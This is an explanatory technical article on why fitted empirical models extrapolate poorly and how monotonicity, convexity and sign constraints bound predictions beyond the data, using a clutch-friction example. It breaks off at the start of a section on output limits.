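# Why models fitted to data fail outside that data, and whether monotonicity and sign constraints help

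## Fitting a model and using it outside its data

An empirical model is a function that predicts one quantity from others and whose form or coefficients come from measurements. Engineers use such models to predict quantities such as the strength of hot metal, the fuel efficiency of cars and the friction of brakes. Extrapolation means using a model at inputs beyond those measured, and the predictions are often poor. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, warn that a model with a good score on its training data can still fail dramatically outside them. One proposed remedy is to restrict the fit using partial knowledge of the physics, such as that friction falls as a plate heats up or that a mass is never negative. These restrictions are called shape constraints, and experiments disagree about how much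 they help.

### A clutch plate on a test rig

A clutch transmits force by pressing plates together. Its designer needs the coefficient of friction, the friction force divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. *Predicting Friction System Performance with Symbolic Regression and Genetic Programming* (Kronberger, Kommenda and colleagues, 2021) describes one standard way to measure it. A test rig spins a disk at a set speed and presses it against a fixed disk until it stops. The stopping time gives the average coefficient for that cycle. The operators repeat the cycle several times at each pressure.

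Suppose an engineer runs 100 such tests at pressures between 2 and 6 megapascals and plate temperatures between 50 and 150 °C (the numbers are invented). Pressure p and temperature T are the inputs, and the friction coefficient μ is the output. Two tests at the same settings will give slightly different values of μ, called noise, because the timing is imperfect and no two surfaces are identical. Some of what looks like noise has a cause that an extra input can capture. For example, friction in the brake tests dropped as the material wore down, so the number of cycles already run became an input too.

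To fit a model the engineer first picks a model class, the set of functions from which the method may choose. A modest one contains every function of the form f(p, T) = a + bp + cT, with three coefficients to set. The cubic polynomials in p and T have ten. A neural network may have thousands. Symbolic regression, a method that recurs in the experiments on shape constraints, searches for a formula and leaves its structure open as well as its coefficients. Least squares then selects the member of the class with the smallest sum of squared errors over the tests:

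Σ (μᵢ − f(pᵢ, Tᵢ))²

An error of 0.02 therefore counts four times as much as an error of 0.01.

A flexible class can fit the noise, which lowers the sum above. As the usual safeguard, the engineer fits the model to 80 of the tests and computes its error on the other 20, the held-out test data. But if the 20 are chosen at random, they come from the same range of pressures and temperatures as the rest. The region the measurements cover is called the training domain. A low error on the 20 tests is good evidence about prediction inside that region, called in-domain prediction, but very little evidence about prediction for a plate at 220 °C.

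### Why extrapolation needs an assumption

Let f be a model that fits the clutch tests as well as anyone could wish, and for any number c define

g(p, T) = f(p, T) + c · max(0, T − 150)²

Up to 150 °C the added term is zero, so f and g give the same prediction for every test, including the held-out ones. At 220 °C they differ by 4,900c. If f predicts a friction coefficient of 0.10 there, then g predicts 0.59 for c = 0.0001 and −0.39 for c = −0.0001. Infinitely many values of c are possible, and they all give the same errors on the tests, so we can't use those errors to choose between them.

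A problem is ill-posed when the information given does not determine a single answer. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) calls extrapolation ill-posed because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the training domain. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as any inference about a function at inputs outside the support of the data, which is roughly the set of inputs that the sampling process can produce. They likewise conclude that extrapolation is impossible without some added assumption.

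Natural functions cause the same trouble as g, whose switch at exactly 150 °C may seem contrived. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with the exponential 4^(x−1) on the interval from 1 to 2. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they equal 2.25 and 2. At x = 10, the square is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. The paper's other pair is the sine wave and a polynomial of degree nine, which stay within about 1.1 percent of each other over one full period and then separate.

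With exact measurements one could still tell a square from an exponential. Noise takes that possibility away by degrees, and Aguilar and colleagues prove a bound on how well any procedure can do. Take two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training domain is ε, and n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever rule someone uses to pick the true candidate from these measurements, for at least one of the two candidates its chance of being right is no higher than

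Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound covers held-out error, and also cross-validation, which repeats the hold-out procedure on different portions of the data. In the clutch example, let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.01 and let two candidate curves differ by 0.0005. With 100 tests the bound is about 60 percent, not much better than a coin toss. With 10,000 tests it rises to 99 percent, so more data can settle a contest between two given curves. It can't settle the contest between f and g, for which ε is zero and the bound stays at 50 percent for any n.

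So every out-of-domain prediction rests on an assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann sort these assumptions into three groups. First, an analyst can assume that one parametric form, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. Second, the analyst can assume that a mechanism, such as a physical law or a causal structure, operates the same way outside the data as inside. Third, the analyst can assume that general properties, such as smoothness, periodicity or monotonicity, carry over from the measured region to the rest. Shape constraints belong to this third group. If the analyst doesn't choose an assumption, the fitting method supplies a default. For example, models that average many decision trees continue at a constant value beyond the data, whether or not anyone believes that the real quantity does.

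### What counts as outside

Hard braking heats a plate, so suppose the high-pressure tests mostly ran hot and the low-pressure tests mostly ran cool. A plate at 6 megapascals and 50 °C is within the measured range of each input, but no test was close to that combination. Does a prediction for that plate count as extrapolation?

One definition counts a point as outside the data only if it falls outside the range of at least one input, so the ranges form a box around the data. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) assessed this definition alongside several others in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, which concerns models that predict the behaviour of chemicals from their molecular structure. They point out that a box ignores correlation between inputs and can't reveal empty regions within it.

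The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points, is tighter. In two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around them. It would probably cut off the cool, high-pressure corner, but it can still contain large gaps. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of points arranged on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. They prefer to estimate how densely the data lie around each point and treat low-density regions as outside. A density estimate can handle holes and separate clusters, but someone has to choose the smoothing width and the threshold, and Schultz and colleagues concede that a model's domain has no unique, universal definition.

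Whether a prediction counts as extrapolation can depend on the definition. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data when there are more than about 100 inputs, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. By that standard, nearly every prediction from a large model is extrapolation. Judging by the density of the data can give the opposite answer. Schultz and colleagues cite earlier work in which density estimates showed that many supposed tests of extrapolation had taken place where data were plentiful. Distance from the hull also doesn't exactly match the difficulty of a prediction. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than at a sparse spot inside it,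 although points outside are harder in most practical cases. In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) say that the hull definition is not completely compatible with the one based on the support of the training distribution.

Sahigara and colleagues check the boundary by comparing a model's error on test cases labelled outside it with its error on those labelled inside. If the error is lower for the outside cases, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

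The box of input ranges is often good enough for problems with few inputs. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021) use it for the out-of-domain tests in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*. They fit models to the inner part of the ranges and compute the error on the margins. This is mild extrapolation, since the test points lie next to the training domain.

### Conditions on the shape of a function

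A shape constraint is a condition that a model's output or its derivatives must satisfy throughout a stated region of inputs. Haider and colleagues use the following conditions, written here for a function f of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on.

| Property | Condition throughout the region | What it would mean for a clutch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | f(x) ≥ 0 | The friction coefficient is never below zero |
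| Bounded output | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | The coefficient stays between two known limits |
| Non-decreasing in xᵢ | ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 | Plate temperature (as the output) never falls as braking energy rises |
| Non-increasing in xᵢ | ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ 0 | Friction never rises with temperature |
| Convexity in xᵢ | ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ≥ 0 | Falling friction falls ever more slowly as the plate heats up |

Reversing the inequality for non-negativity or convexity gives non-positivity or concavity. A monotonicity constraint restricts the direction of change, while a sign constraint restricts the sign of an output or a coefficient. In simple models the two can be equivalent. For example, if friction is modeled as f(p, T) = a + bp + cT, requiring c ≤ 0 is the same as requiring that friction never rise with temperature.

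The region where a constraint applies matters as much as the inequality itself. A constraint imposed only between 50 and 150 °C would not exclude any of the functions g, which differ only above 150 °C. If the constraints extend to 220 °C, non-negativity excludes the version that predicts −0.39 and monotonicity excludes the one that predicts 0.59, but many small negative values of c satisfy both constraints. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, therefore ask for models that respect the constraints throughout a bounded input space, both inside the training domain and beyond it.

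Some of this knowledge follows from what a quantity is. Masses and friction coefficients, for example, can't be negative. Some comes from long experience with similar systems. In the brake-test study, Kronberger and colleagues explain that friction depends on the fine structure of the surfaces, the lubricant, the sliding speed, the pressure, the temperature and more, so an accurate formula is very hard to derive from physical principles. But engineers know that the coefficient falls as temperature rises for every material, though its level and rate of decline vary between materials. This tells us only the direction of the change. The formulas a − bT, a·exp(−bT) and a/(1 + bT), with a and b positive, all fall with temperature T over the range where a clutch operates, but they diverge at high T.

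For a related data set from friction plates, Kronberger and colleagues took their shape constraints from specialists, who required that static friction, the grip before the plates slip, never rise with pressure or temperature. They did not constrain how it varies with velocity. The specialists also required that the stress needed to deform hot aluminium never rise with temperature.

A monotonicity constraint makes a model's output move in only one direction as one input increases and the others stay fixed. In raw measurements, the other inputs usually change too. If a plate both heats up and wears during a test run, a plot of friction against temperature mixes the two effects. An engineer who chooses the constraint from such a plot may mistake the effect of wear for the effect of heat.

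### Scoring predictions, and two claims

Errors in friction coefficients and errors in megapascals are not comparable as they stand. The experiments on symbolic regression therefore report the normalized mean squared error (NMSE), which divides the mean squared error by the variance of the measured outputs and, in the version of Haider and colleagues, expresses the result in percent:

NMSE = 100 · (mean of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²) / (variance of y)

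Here yᵢ is a measured value and ŷᵢ is the prediction for it. For example, suppose four held-out plates have friction coefficients of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.13 and their variance is 0.0005. A model that predicts 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16 has a mean squared error of 0.00005, so its NMSE is 10. Predicting 0.13 for every plate gives an NMSE of 100. NMSE has no upper limit, and one very inaccurate extrapolation can dominate it. A model that gets the first three plates exactly right but predicts 0.26 for the last has an NMSE of 500.

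In the symbolic regression tests, the noise level is the variance of the added noise as a percentage of the variance of the true signal. At 100 percent, the two variances are equal. Haider and colleagues add noise only to the data used for fitting and for choosing settings, so the true function can still reach an NMSE of zero on the test data. It couldn't if the test measurements were noisy too.

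Kronberger and colleagues tested whether shape constraints improve the predictive accuracy of symbolic regression. Haider and colleagues then hypothesized more specifically that constraints improve out-of-domain predictions and make the fit more robust to noise. Constraints could improve out-of-domain predictions because they rule out some of the ways a model could continue where there are no measurements to do so. They could also make the fit more robust because a flexible model bends to follow noise, and some of those bends would violate the constraints.

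A model can obey its constraints without either claim being true. A flat line at the average friction coefficient is never negative and never rises with temperature, but it is useless for design. A fair test must therefore check separately whether the model obeys the constraint, whether its error decreases inside the training domain, and whether its error decreases outside it.

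## Why fitted models fail outside their data

A fitted model can fail outside its data for two reasons. First, measurement noise causes small errors in the coefficients, which may barely affect predictions inside the training domain but dominate them outside it. Second, the model class imposes a form on predictions beyond the data, and the real quantity may not follow it. More measurements from the same domain reduce the error from noise but can't correct that form.

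### Noise that grows with distance

The effect of noise is clearest in polynomials, where we can calculate it. If we rescale the temperature in the clutch tests to a variable x, so that 50 °C becomes −1 and 150 °C becomes 1, a plate at 200 °C is at x = 2. Suppose an engineer takes n evenly spaced measurements between x = −1 and x = 1, each with independent noise of standard deviation s, and fits a polynomial of degree d by least squares.

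Any such polynomial is a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family that begins P₀(x) = 1, P₁(x) = x and P₂(x) = (3x² − 1)/2. The product of two different members averages to zero over the interval, so least squares can estimate the weight on each one almost independently of the others. The square of Pₖ averages 1/(2k + 1), which gives its estimated weight a variance of about (2k + 1)s²/n. The prediction at x multiplies each weight by Pₖ(x), and the variances add up:

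variance of the prediction at x ≈ (s²/n) · Σ (2k + 1) Pₖ(x)², summed over k = 0, …, d

The approximation is good when n is well above d². Inside the interval, no Pₖ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Outside it, Pₖ(x) grows roughly like (x + √(x² − 1))ᵏ, or by a factor of about 3.7 for each extra degree at x = 2. With 100 measurements and s = 0.1, the standard deviation of the prediction is as follows.

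| Degree | x = 0 (centre) | x = 1 (edge of the data) | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

These errors can occur even when the model class contains the true function. Suppose the true relation is a straight line. The polynomials of degree five include every straight line, so if the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times, the average prediction at x = 2 would be correct. But the prediction from a single experiment is typically off by about 6.4, or 64 times the noise in one measurement. To reduce that error to the straight-line fit's 0.036, the engineer would need about three million measurements instead of 100. With the clutch noise of 0.01, all the figures in the table shrink to a tenth, but the standard deviation at 200 °C is still 0.64, for a friction coefficient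 of around 0.1.

Models with very few coefficients also extrapolate poorly if they grow fast enough. Aguilar and colleagues generated noisy data from an exponential on the interval from 1 to 2 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the output, which is the correct form and has only two coefficients. The mean absolute error, as a percentage of the mean size of the true values, was 1.1 percent on that interval and 12.8 percent between 2 and 10, where the standard deviation across the three runs was 8.8. A small error in the growth rate causes a much larger error in the output over eight units of x than over one.

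A lower degree reduces the effect of noise, but lower-degree polynomials may not approximate the true function well. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) works out the best compromise for functions that have a convergent power series around every point of the interval, such as 1/(1 + x²). Without noise, least-squares polynomials converge to such a function as their degree rises, both inside the interval and for a limited distance outside it. For 1/(1 + x²), the limit is x = √2, about 1.41. The function is smooth there, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i, which limits how far along the real line the polynomials converge.

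When measurements have errors of size up to ε, raising the degree of the fit reduces the error from stopping at a finite degree but increases the error from noise. At the degree that balances the two, the remaining error is proportional to a power of ε, apart from slowly varying factors. The power is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 at the limit. For 1/(1 + x²) at x = 1.2, it is about 0.29, so measurement errors of one part in a million lead to a prediction error of the order of one part in sixty, before constant factors. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other procedure, linear or nonlinear, can do meaningfully better in the worst case given only the measurements and this degree of smoothness. Any meaningful improvement requires further knowledge about the function, and a shape constraint is one candidate.

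More measurements help if their errors are independent and random, because such errors average out, but the number needed to keep the extrapolation stable grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. If the errors are only known to be bounded, as with a sensor that reads slightly wrong in an unknown pattern, taking more measurements over the same range stops helping beyond a certain number.

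### How each model class continues

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) argues that extrapolation is difficult because flexible models, such as neural networks, make almost no assumptions about the process that generated the data. That fairly describes how they behave within the range of the data, but outside it each class of model behaves in a fairly definite way.

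Far from zero, a polynomial's highest-power term dominates its value. Aguilar and colleagues used SINDy, a method that selects a few terms from a list of candidates, to fit powers of x to noiseless values of a sine wave between −π and π. The error rounded to 0.0 percent within that range but exceeded 9,999 percent between π and 3π. Because the data had no noise, the large error came only from extending the polynomial beyond the data. A sine wave stays between −1 and 1, and every non-constant polynomial eventually leaves those bounds.

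A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function to the result. The most common choice for a long time was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A network of such units is a patchwork of flat pieces, and since the number of pieces is finite, it must become a straight line sooner or later in any direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, ask how soon. They consider a network with one hidden layer and fit it by gradient descent on the squared error, in an idealized setting known as the neural tangent kernel regime: the layer is infinitely wide, the initial weights are random with a certain scale, and the descent steps are infinitesimal. Take a direction v from the origin and a point tv that moves outward as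 t increases. Their first theorem states that, for any fixed h > 0,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥ · h as t → ∞

where the slope βᵥ depends on the direction and on the training data. The measured slope comes within any tolerance δ of βᵥ at a distance proportional to 1/δ. Real networks straighten faster than this suggests. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary networks, with various depths, widths and learning rates, just outside the training range, and the lines always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with more layers. They also show that networks whose layers multiply their outputs together continue as polynomials instead, with a degree no higher than the number of multiplied factors.

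Continuing in a straight line is fine if the true function is linear, and Xu and colleagues prove conditions under which such a network finds the right line. The target must be linear and free of noise, the network and training must be as in the first theorem, and the training distribution must contain a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. The fitted network then converges to the target everywhere as the number of samples grows. Ordinary linear regression requires only that the inputs do not all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. In experiments where one input was always positive or one was held constant, the networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. The clutch tests would violate the condition on directions, since every pressure and temperature in them is positive. Subtracting the average from each input, a common step before fitting, usually puts the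 origin among the data.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks with 64 hidden units to y = x² between −3 and 3. Above x = 3, the ReLU network's predictions follow a line close to 6x − 9, so it predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and about 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900. They also tried GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many recent language models use. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other, but a network that has fitted a symmetric curve normally contains units facing both ways, so the whole network does not flatten on one side. Their GELU network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000, and was similarly low at x = −200.

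Other activation functions level off. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, approaches −1 or 1, and the sigmoid approaches 0 or 1. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that the output of a single-input network of such units converges exponentially to a constant on each side of the data. In their proof, as the input grows, each unit in the first layer receives a large positive or negative number and saturates. The second layer then receives almost constant inputs and produces almost constant outputs, and the same happens in each later layer up to the prediction.

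In their main text, they describe the network as converging as it approaches the border of the training domain, but their proof covers only what happens as the input moves beyond the border, where the rate of convergence depends on the fitted weights. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² kept rising past 9, its value at the edge of the data, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. An engineer who assumes that a saturating network stays at the last measured value could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

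Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute poor extrapolation to a lack of variety in a network's building blocks. They tried a small change, using a weighted sum of sigmoid networks with different numbers of layers. The mean squared extrapolation error on a sine wave fell from 1.172 to 0.082. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 0.5 over a full period, less than half that of the standard network. The error also fell from 1.592 to 0.416 on a more complicated periodic function and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On tanh itself, it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076, because the standard network levels off as tanh does and the change weakened that tendency.

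The new design also levels off to a constant, because it is a sum of functions that each level off to a constant. Its gains must therefore come from the range before it levels off. Results on a series of electricity data are consistent with this, because the squared error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest extrapolation window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest.

Not every ReLU network's predictions follow a straight line outside its data. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight data sets with many inputs, such as images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions of networks of several designs moved towards a constant, which was close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. Many of these networks rescale the values between layers or confine the output to a fixed range, which limits how extreme a prediction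 can be. The straight-line result is most relevant to regression with few inputs and no such steps, and most engineering models are of this kind.

Outside their data, models built from decision trees predict constants. A tree divides the inputs into boxes by comparing them with thresholds, and in each box it predicts the average of the training outputs there. If the highest temperature threshold is 143 °C, otherwise identical plates at 160 °C and 400 °C fall into the same box and get the same prediction. A random forest averages many trees, so it can never predict a value outside the range of the training outputs. TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, showed a similar limit in tests by Aguilar and colleagues. Even after they took logarithms of both input and output, which turns a power law into a straight line, its predictions stayed within the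 range of the training outputs. Its out-of-domain error was 85 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for ordinary least squares on the same logarithms.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. The analyst supplies a prior mean m, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at x and x′ are correlated. The prediction has the form

f(x) = m + Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

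where the weights wᵢ come from the data. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between the two inputs, and the usual ones fade to zero as the difference grows. All the terms in the sum then vanish far from the data, and the prediction returns to m. With the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) and a length scale ℓ of 20 °C, the correlation between a plate at 220 °C and one at 150 °C is about 0.002. If the engineer left m at zero, the model will predict almost no friction at 220 °C. At least the model's stated uncertainty also returns to its prior level, so the engineer gets a warning that a random forest does not provide in the same way. Periodic kernels are stationary as well, but they don't fade, and predictions from them repeat the measured pattern.

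Symbolic regression has no single way of extrapolating because the search determines the formula's structure. If the search allows division, a formula can contain a pole, where the denominator is zero and the value is infinite. Suppose a friction formula includes the term 0.1/(T − 180). Between 50 and 150 °C the term never exceeds 0.0034 in size, a third of the noise in one test, but it subtracts 0.1 at 179 °C and adds 0.1 at 181 °C. Exponentials cause errors over wider ranges. For example, 0.1 · exp((T − 200)/10) stays below 0.001 up to 150 °C but reaches 0.74 at 220 °C. Terms like these can enter a formula because they help fit a little noise, and the data do not show how they behave at higher temperatures.

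The same freedom means symbolic regression can find a formula that stays correct outside the data. In *ViSymRe*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) fitted several kinds of model to benchmark problems with known formulas and at most three variables. They added noise at a level of 0.01 to the training data, then doubled the range of the inputs. A standard neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine, which like a Gaussian process predicts from similarity to training points, all fitted well in-domain, but their errors rose steeply outside. The errors of the formula-finding methods rose less. Li and colleagues' own method had low median and peak errors in both regions. The other formula searches had clearly higher median errors out-of-domain than in-domain, which Li and colleagues attribute to fitting the noise. These benchmarks favour symbolic regression because short formulas made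 from familiar operations generated the data, and no one knows whether such a formula exists for a friction plate.

Training in advance can also determine how a model extends the data. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on a large collection of time series, tends to predict waves, which helps when the true function is a wave. In Aguilar and colleagues' tests, it continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9 percent. When they gave it data from the polynomial that nearly coincides with the sine over the measured range, its forecast still followed the sine wave to within 9.5 percent, and its error against the polynomial was 99.8 percent.

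### Must the model class contain the true function?

Rocha and colleagues argue from cases like these that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses to predict is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. A close approximation isn't enough, because it is known to be close only where there were data. They name two conditions for extrapolation. The model class must contain the true function (representability), and the training data must determine which member of the class it is (observability).

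The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, and a network trained on an interval that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them gives it no information about the other forty-seven. ReLU networks extrapolate straight targets better than curved ones, which is the best evidence that poor extrapolation isn't due to too little data or imperfect training, since those should affect both alike. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks with tanh units likewise extrapolated tanh functions but not others, and only when the training range was wide enough.

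Rocha and colleagues ran a formula search on 1,200 noiseless points from sin(x² + y²), all at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. The search recovered the formula to within rounding error, so the result can predict at any distance. When they removed sine from the permitted operations, the best remaining formula was wrong and had a residual of 0.022.

The principle is too strong as a claim about low error, though. No polynomial equals 1/(1 + x²), but by Demanet and Townsend's theorem, polynomials of rising degree approximate it as closely as one likes anywhere up to x = 1.41, given exact measurements. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study functions of many inputs that are very smooth and depend less and less on the later inputs, as is common in models of physical systems with uncertain parameters. They prove that polynomials and suitably designed tanh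 networks can predict these functions throughout a box larger than the training domain, with an error that shrinks as a power of the number of samples, plus a controlled contribution from noise. The box can be larger for smoother functions. In an experiment with a formula for the weight of a wing, a network's out-of-domain error kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than its in-domain error.

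The theorem of Adcock and colleagues doesn't contradict the result that tanh networks settle to constants, because it concerns a bounded region. A network may track the true function across that region and flatten beyond it. The theorem also doesn't make extrapolation easy in problems with only a few inputs. There, they note, an engineer can have either rapid convergence outside the data with exponentially growing instability, or stability with much slower convergence.

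Rocha and colleagues could reply that their criterion is exactness, which an approximation with a small error does not meet. They also accept that a network whose output levels off can stay close to a target that levels off too. But if "generalizes" means "predicts exactly", the principle is nearly true by definition, and it is of little help to a designer who needs the friction at 200 °C to within 5 percent. Their GELU network followed the parabola fairly closely as far as x = 6, twice the range of its data.

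A model can also extrapolate badly when its class contains the true function. The class of degree-five polynomials includes the straight line, but the fits in the table miss it by 6.4. Xu and colleagues found something similar with noiseless data when they trained networks with the activation function z² on quadratic functions. Two-layer networks extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not. The deeper networks can also represent a quadratic if their units include additive constants, because the identity u = ((u + 1)² − (u − 1)²)/4 allows a layer of squares to pass on its input unchanged.

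Xu and colleagues' explanation is that more layers produce polynomials of higher degree. With three hidden layers of squares, the degree can reach eight. Training stops with a small error left over. If that error includes 0.001 times the Legendre polynomial P₈, this term contributes at most 0.001 inside the interval but 7.7 at x = 2. Imperfect training then has the same effect as noise in the measurements. This could be called a failure of observability, since the data did not determine the right member of the class closely enough. Observability would then be a matter of degree, depending on the noise, the precision of the fitting and how far the prediction is from the data.

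Noise also makes it harder to find an exact formula. In Li and colleagues' tests, the share of problems for which two of the competing searches recovered the true formula fell almost to zero at the highest noise level, 0.1. So for an engineer with a hundred noisy tests, a class of functions that contains the true one is valuable mainly if few others in the class fit the data equally well.

### Why the test score reveals neither cause

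In the earlier example, where the true relation is a straight line, the fits of degree one and degree five have almost the same expected error on held-out data. Each term in the variance formula averages to 1 over the training domain, so the average variance of an in-domain prediction from a fit of degree d is (d + 1)s²/n. A held-out measurement adds its own noise, s². With 100 measurements and s = 0.1, the expected mean squared error on held-out data is 0.0102 for degree one and 0.0106 for degree five. Twenty held-out tests can't reliably detect a difference of 4 percent. At x = 2, however, the standard deviation of the degree-five prediction is nearly 180 times that of the degree-one prediction. Held-out tests miss this difference because they lie inside the training domain, and the Legendre polynomials become large only outside it, where the engineer wants a prediction.

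A wrong continuation is even harder to see, since it can leave the in-domain error unchanged. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same tanh network twice on the noiseless sine wave, once with x as the input and once with sin x and cos x. Both versions had an in-domain error of 0.3 percent. The out-of-domain error was 155.9 percent with x as the input and 0.3 percent with sin x and cos x. Because sin x and cos x repeat, every point beyond the data gives the network inputs like those it has already been fitted to.

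A model that fits its data better can extrapolate worse. Rocha and colleagues compared ReLU networks with networks whose units apply a sine, using the function sin(x² + y²). The sine networks had training errors ten to a hundred times lower, but their errors farther from the origin were only about half as large, and the version that fitted best was among the worst at extrapolating.

Fitting the model several times can reveal one of the two causes, noise in the data. If the engineer repeated the experiment and drew all the fitted polynomials of degree five on one graph, the curves would nearly coincide between −1 and 1 and clearly spread apart outside that range. Refitting doesn't reveal the problem when the models all continue the same way outside the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested them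 at distances outside the training range. The networks' average error was 2.42, but they differed from one another by only about 9 percent of that amount. All of them had continued along similar straight lines, so their agreement was a result of the model class and not evidence about the target.

Measurements just beyond the old boundary are far more informative than additional ones inside it. Aguilar and colleagues calculate how well such measurements can separate two candidate functions. The two friction curves discussed earlier differed by only 0.0005 within the measured range, so 100 tests could hardly tell them apart. If the gap between them grew by 0.0005 per degree above 150 °C, twenty tests with the same noise, spread evenly between 150 and 181 °C, would identify the right curve about 98 percent of the time. The calculation requires that the candidates start to diverge at the boundary.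 Two curves that diverge only at 190 °C would fit these measurements equally well, and one of them could still be badly wrong at 220 °C.

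## What a constraint implies about unmeasured inputs

When nobody can take measurements beyond the boundary, a prediction there depends on what else the engineer knows about the function. We can work out how far each piece of knowledge narrows the prediction by finding the values that a function can take there while agreeing with the data and satisfying the constraint it imposes. This doesn't require choosing a fitting method.

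Suppose an engineer knows a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(0.8) = 0.9 and f(1) = 1, and wants f(2). With no further knowledge, f(2) could be anything. If f never falls, f(2) is at least 1, but it has no upper limit, because f could rise at any rate after x = 1.

A concave function's slope never increases. Between 0.8 and 1, f rises at an average rate of 0.5, so if f is concave, it can't rise faster than that beyond x = 1, and f(2) is at most 1.5. The lower limit of 1 still comes from monotonicity, because a concave function can turn sharply downwards. If f is convex instead, f(2) is at least 1.5 and again has no upper limit. If the slope beyond x = 1 lies between m and M, f(2) lies between 1 + m and 1 + M. Monotonicity is the special case in which m is zero and M is infinite.

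The same reasoning applies to the clutch. Suppose its friction coefficient averages 0.14 at 50 °C and 0.12 at 150 °C. If the coefficient never rises with temperature and is never negative, then at 220 °C it lies between 0 and 0.12, a range too wide to be much use to a designer. If it also falls more and more slowly as temperature rises, it can drop by at most another 0.014 by 220 °C, so it lies between 0.106 and 0.12.

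With several inputs, monotonicity can order two points only if one is at least as high as the other in every input. Suppose friction never rises with pressure or temperature. No tests were run near the cool, high-pressure plate at 6 megapascals and 50 °C, but its friction must be at least that measured at 6 megapascals and 150 °C and at most that measured at 2 megapascals and 50 °C. Monotonicity can therefore give both a lower and an upper limit in a part of the measured ranges that has no tests. It gives neither for a plate at 8 megapascals and 40 °C, because every test ran at a lower pressure, which can only raise friction, and a higher temperature, which can only lower it.

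### Noise in the edge values

The limits above assume exact values at the edge of the data. If f(0.8) and f(1) each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lower limit from monotonicity, f(1), has that same standard deviation. The upper limit from concavity extends a line through both points, and equals

f(1) + 5 · (f(1) − f(0.8)) = 6f(1) − 5f(0.8)

Its standard deviation is 0.01 · √(36 + 25), or about 0.08. It would be about 0.7 at ten units beyond the data instead of one. The effect of an error in the slope grows in proportion to distance, while the effect of an error in the edge value stays the same. Taking the slope limits m and M from physics instead of the data therefore greatly reduces the effect of noise.

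If the engineer chooses two points farther apart, such as 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation at x = 2 drops to 0.036. But a concave function's average slope is usually steeper over the longer stretch, so the limit is looser. If the engineer computes the limit from many pairs and keeps the lowest result, the range comes out too narrow on average, because the lowest of several noisy numbers tends to be one that noise has pushed down.

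*Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) deals with the same two quantities, an edge value and a slope, in a design that economists use to compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as an exam mark. The method extends the estimated effect away from the cutoff along a straight line and draws a confidence band around that line. The line is the same however far the analyst extrapolates, but the multiplier that sets the band's width never shrinks as the extrapolation region grows. A band computed for a wide region remains valid on any part of it where the extrapolation assumption holds, even if the assumption fails farther out.

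### Limits on the output

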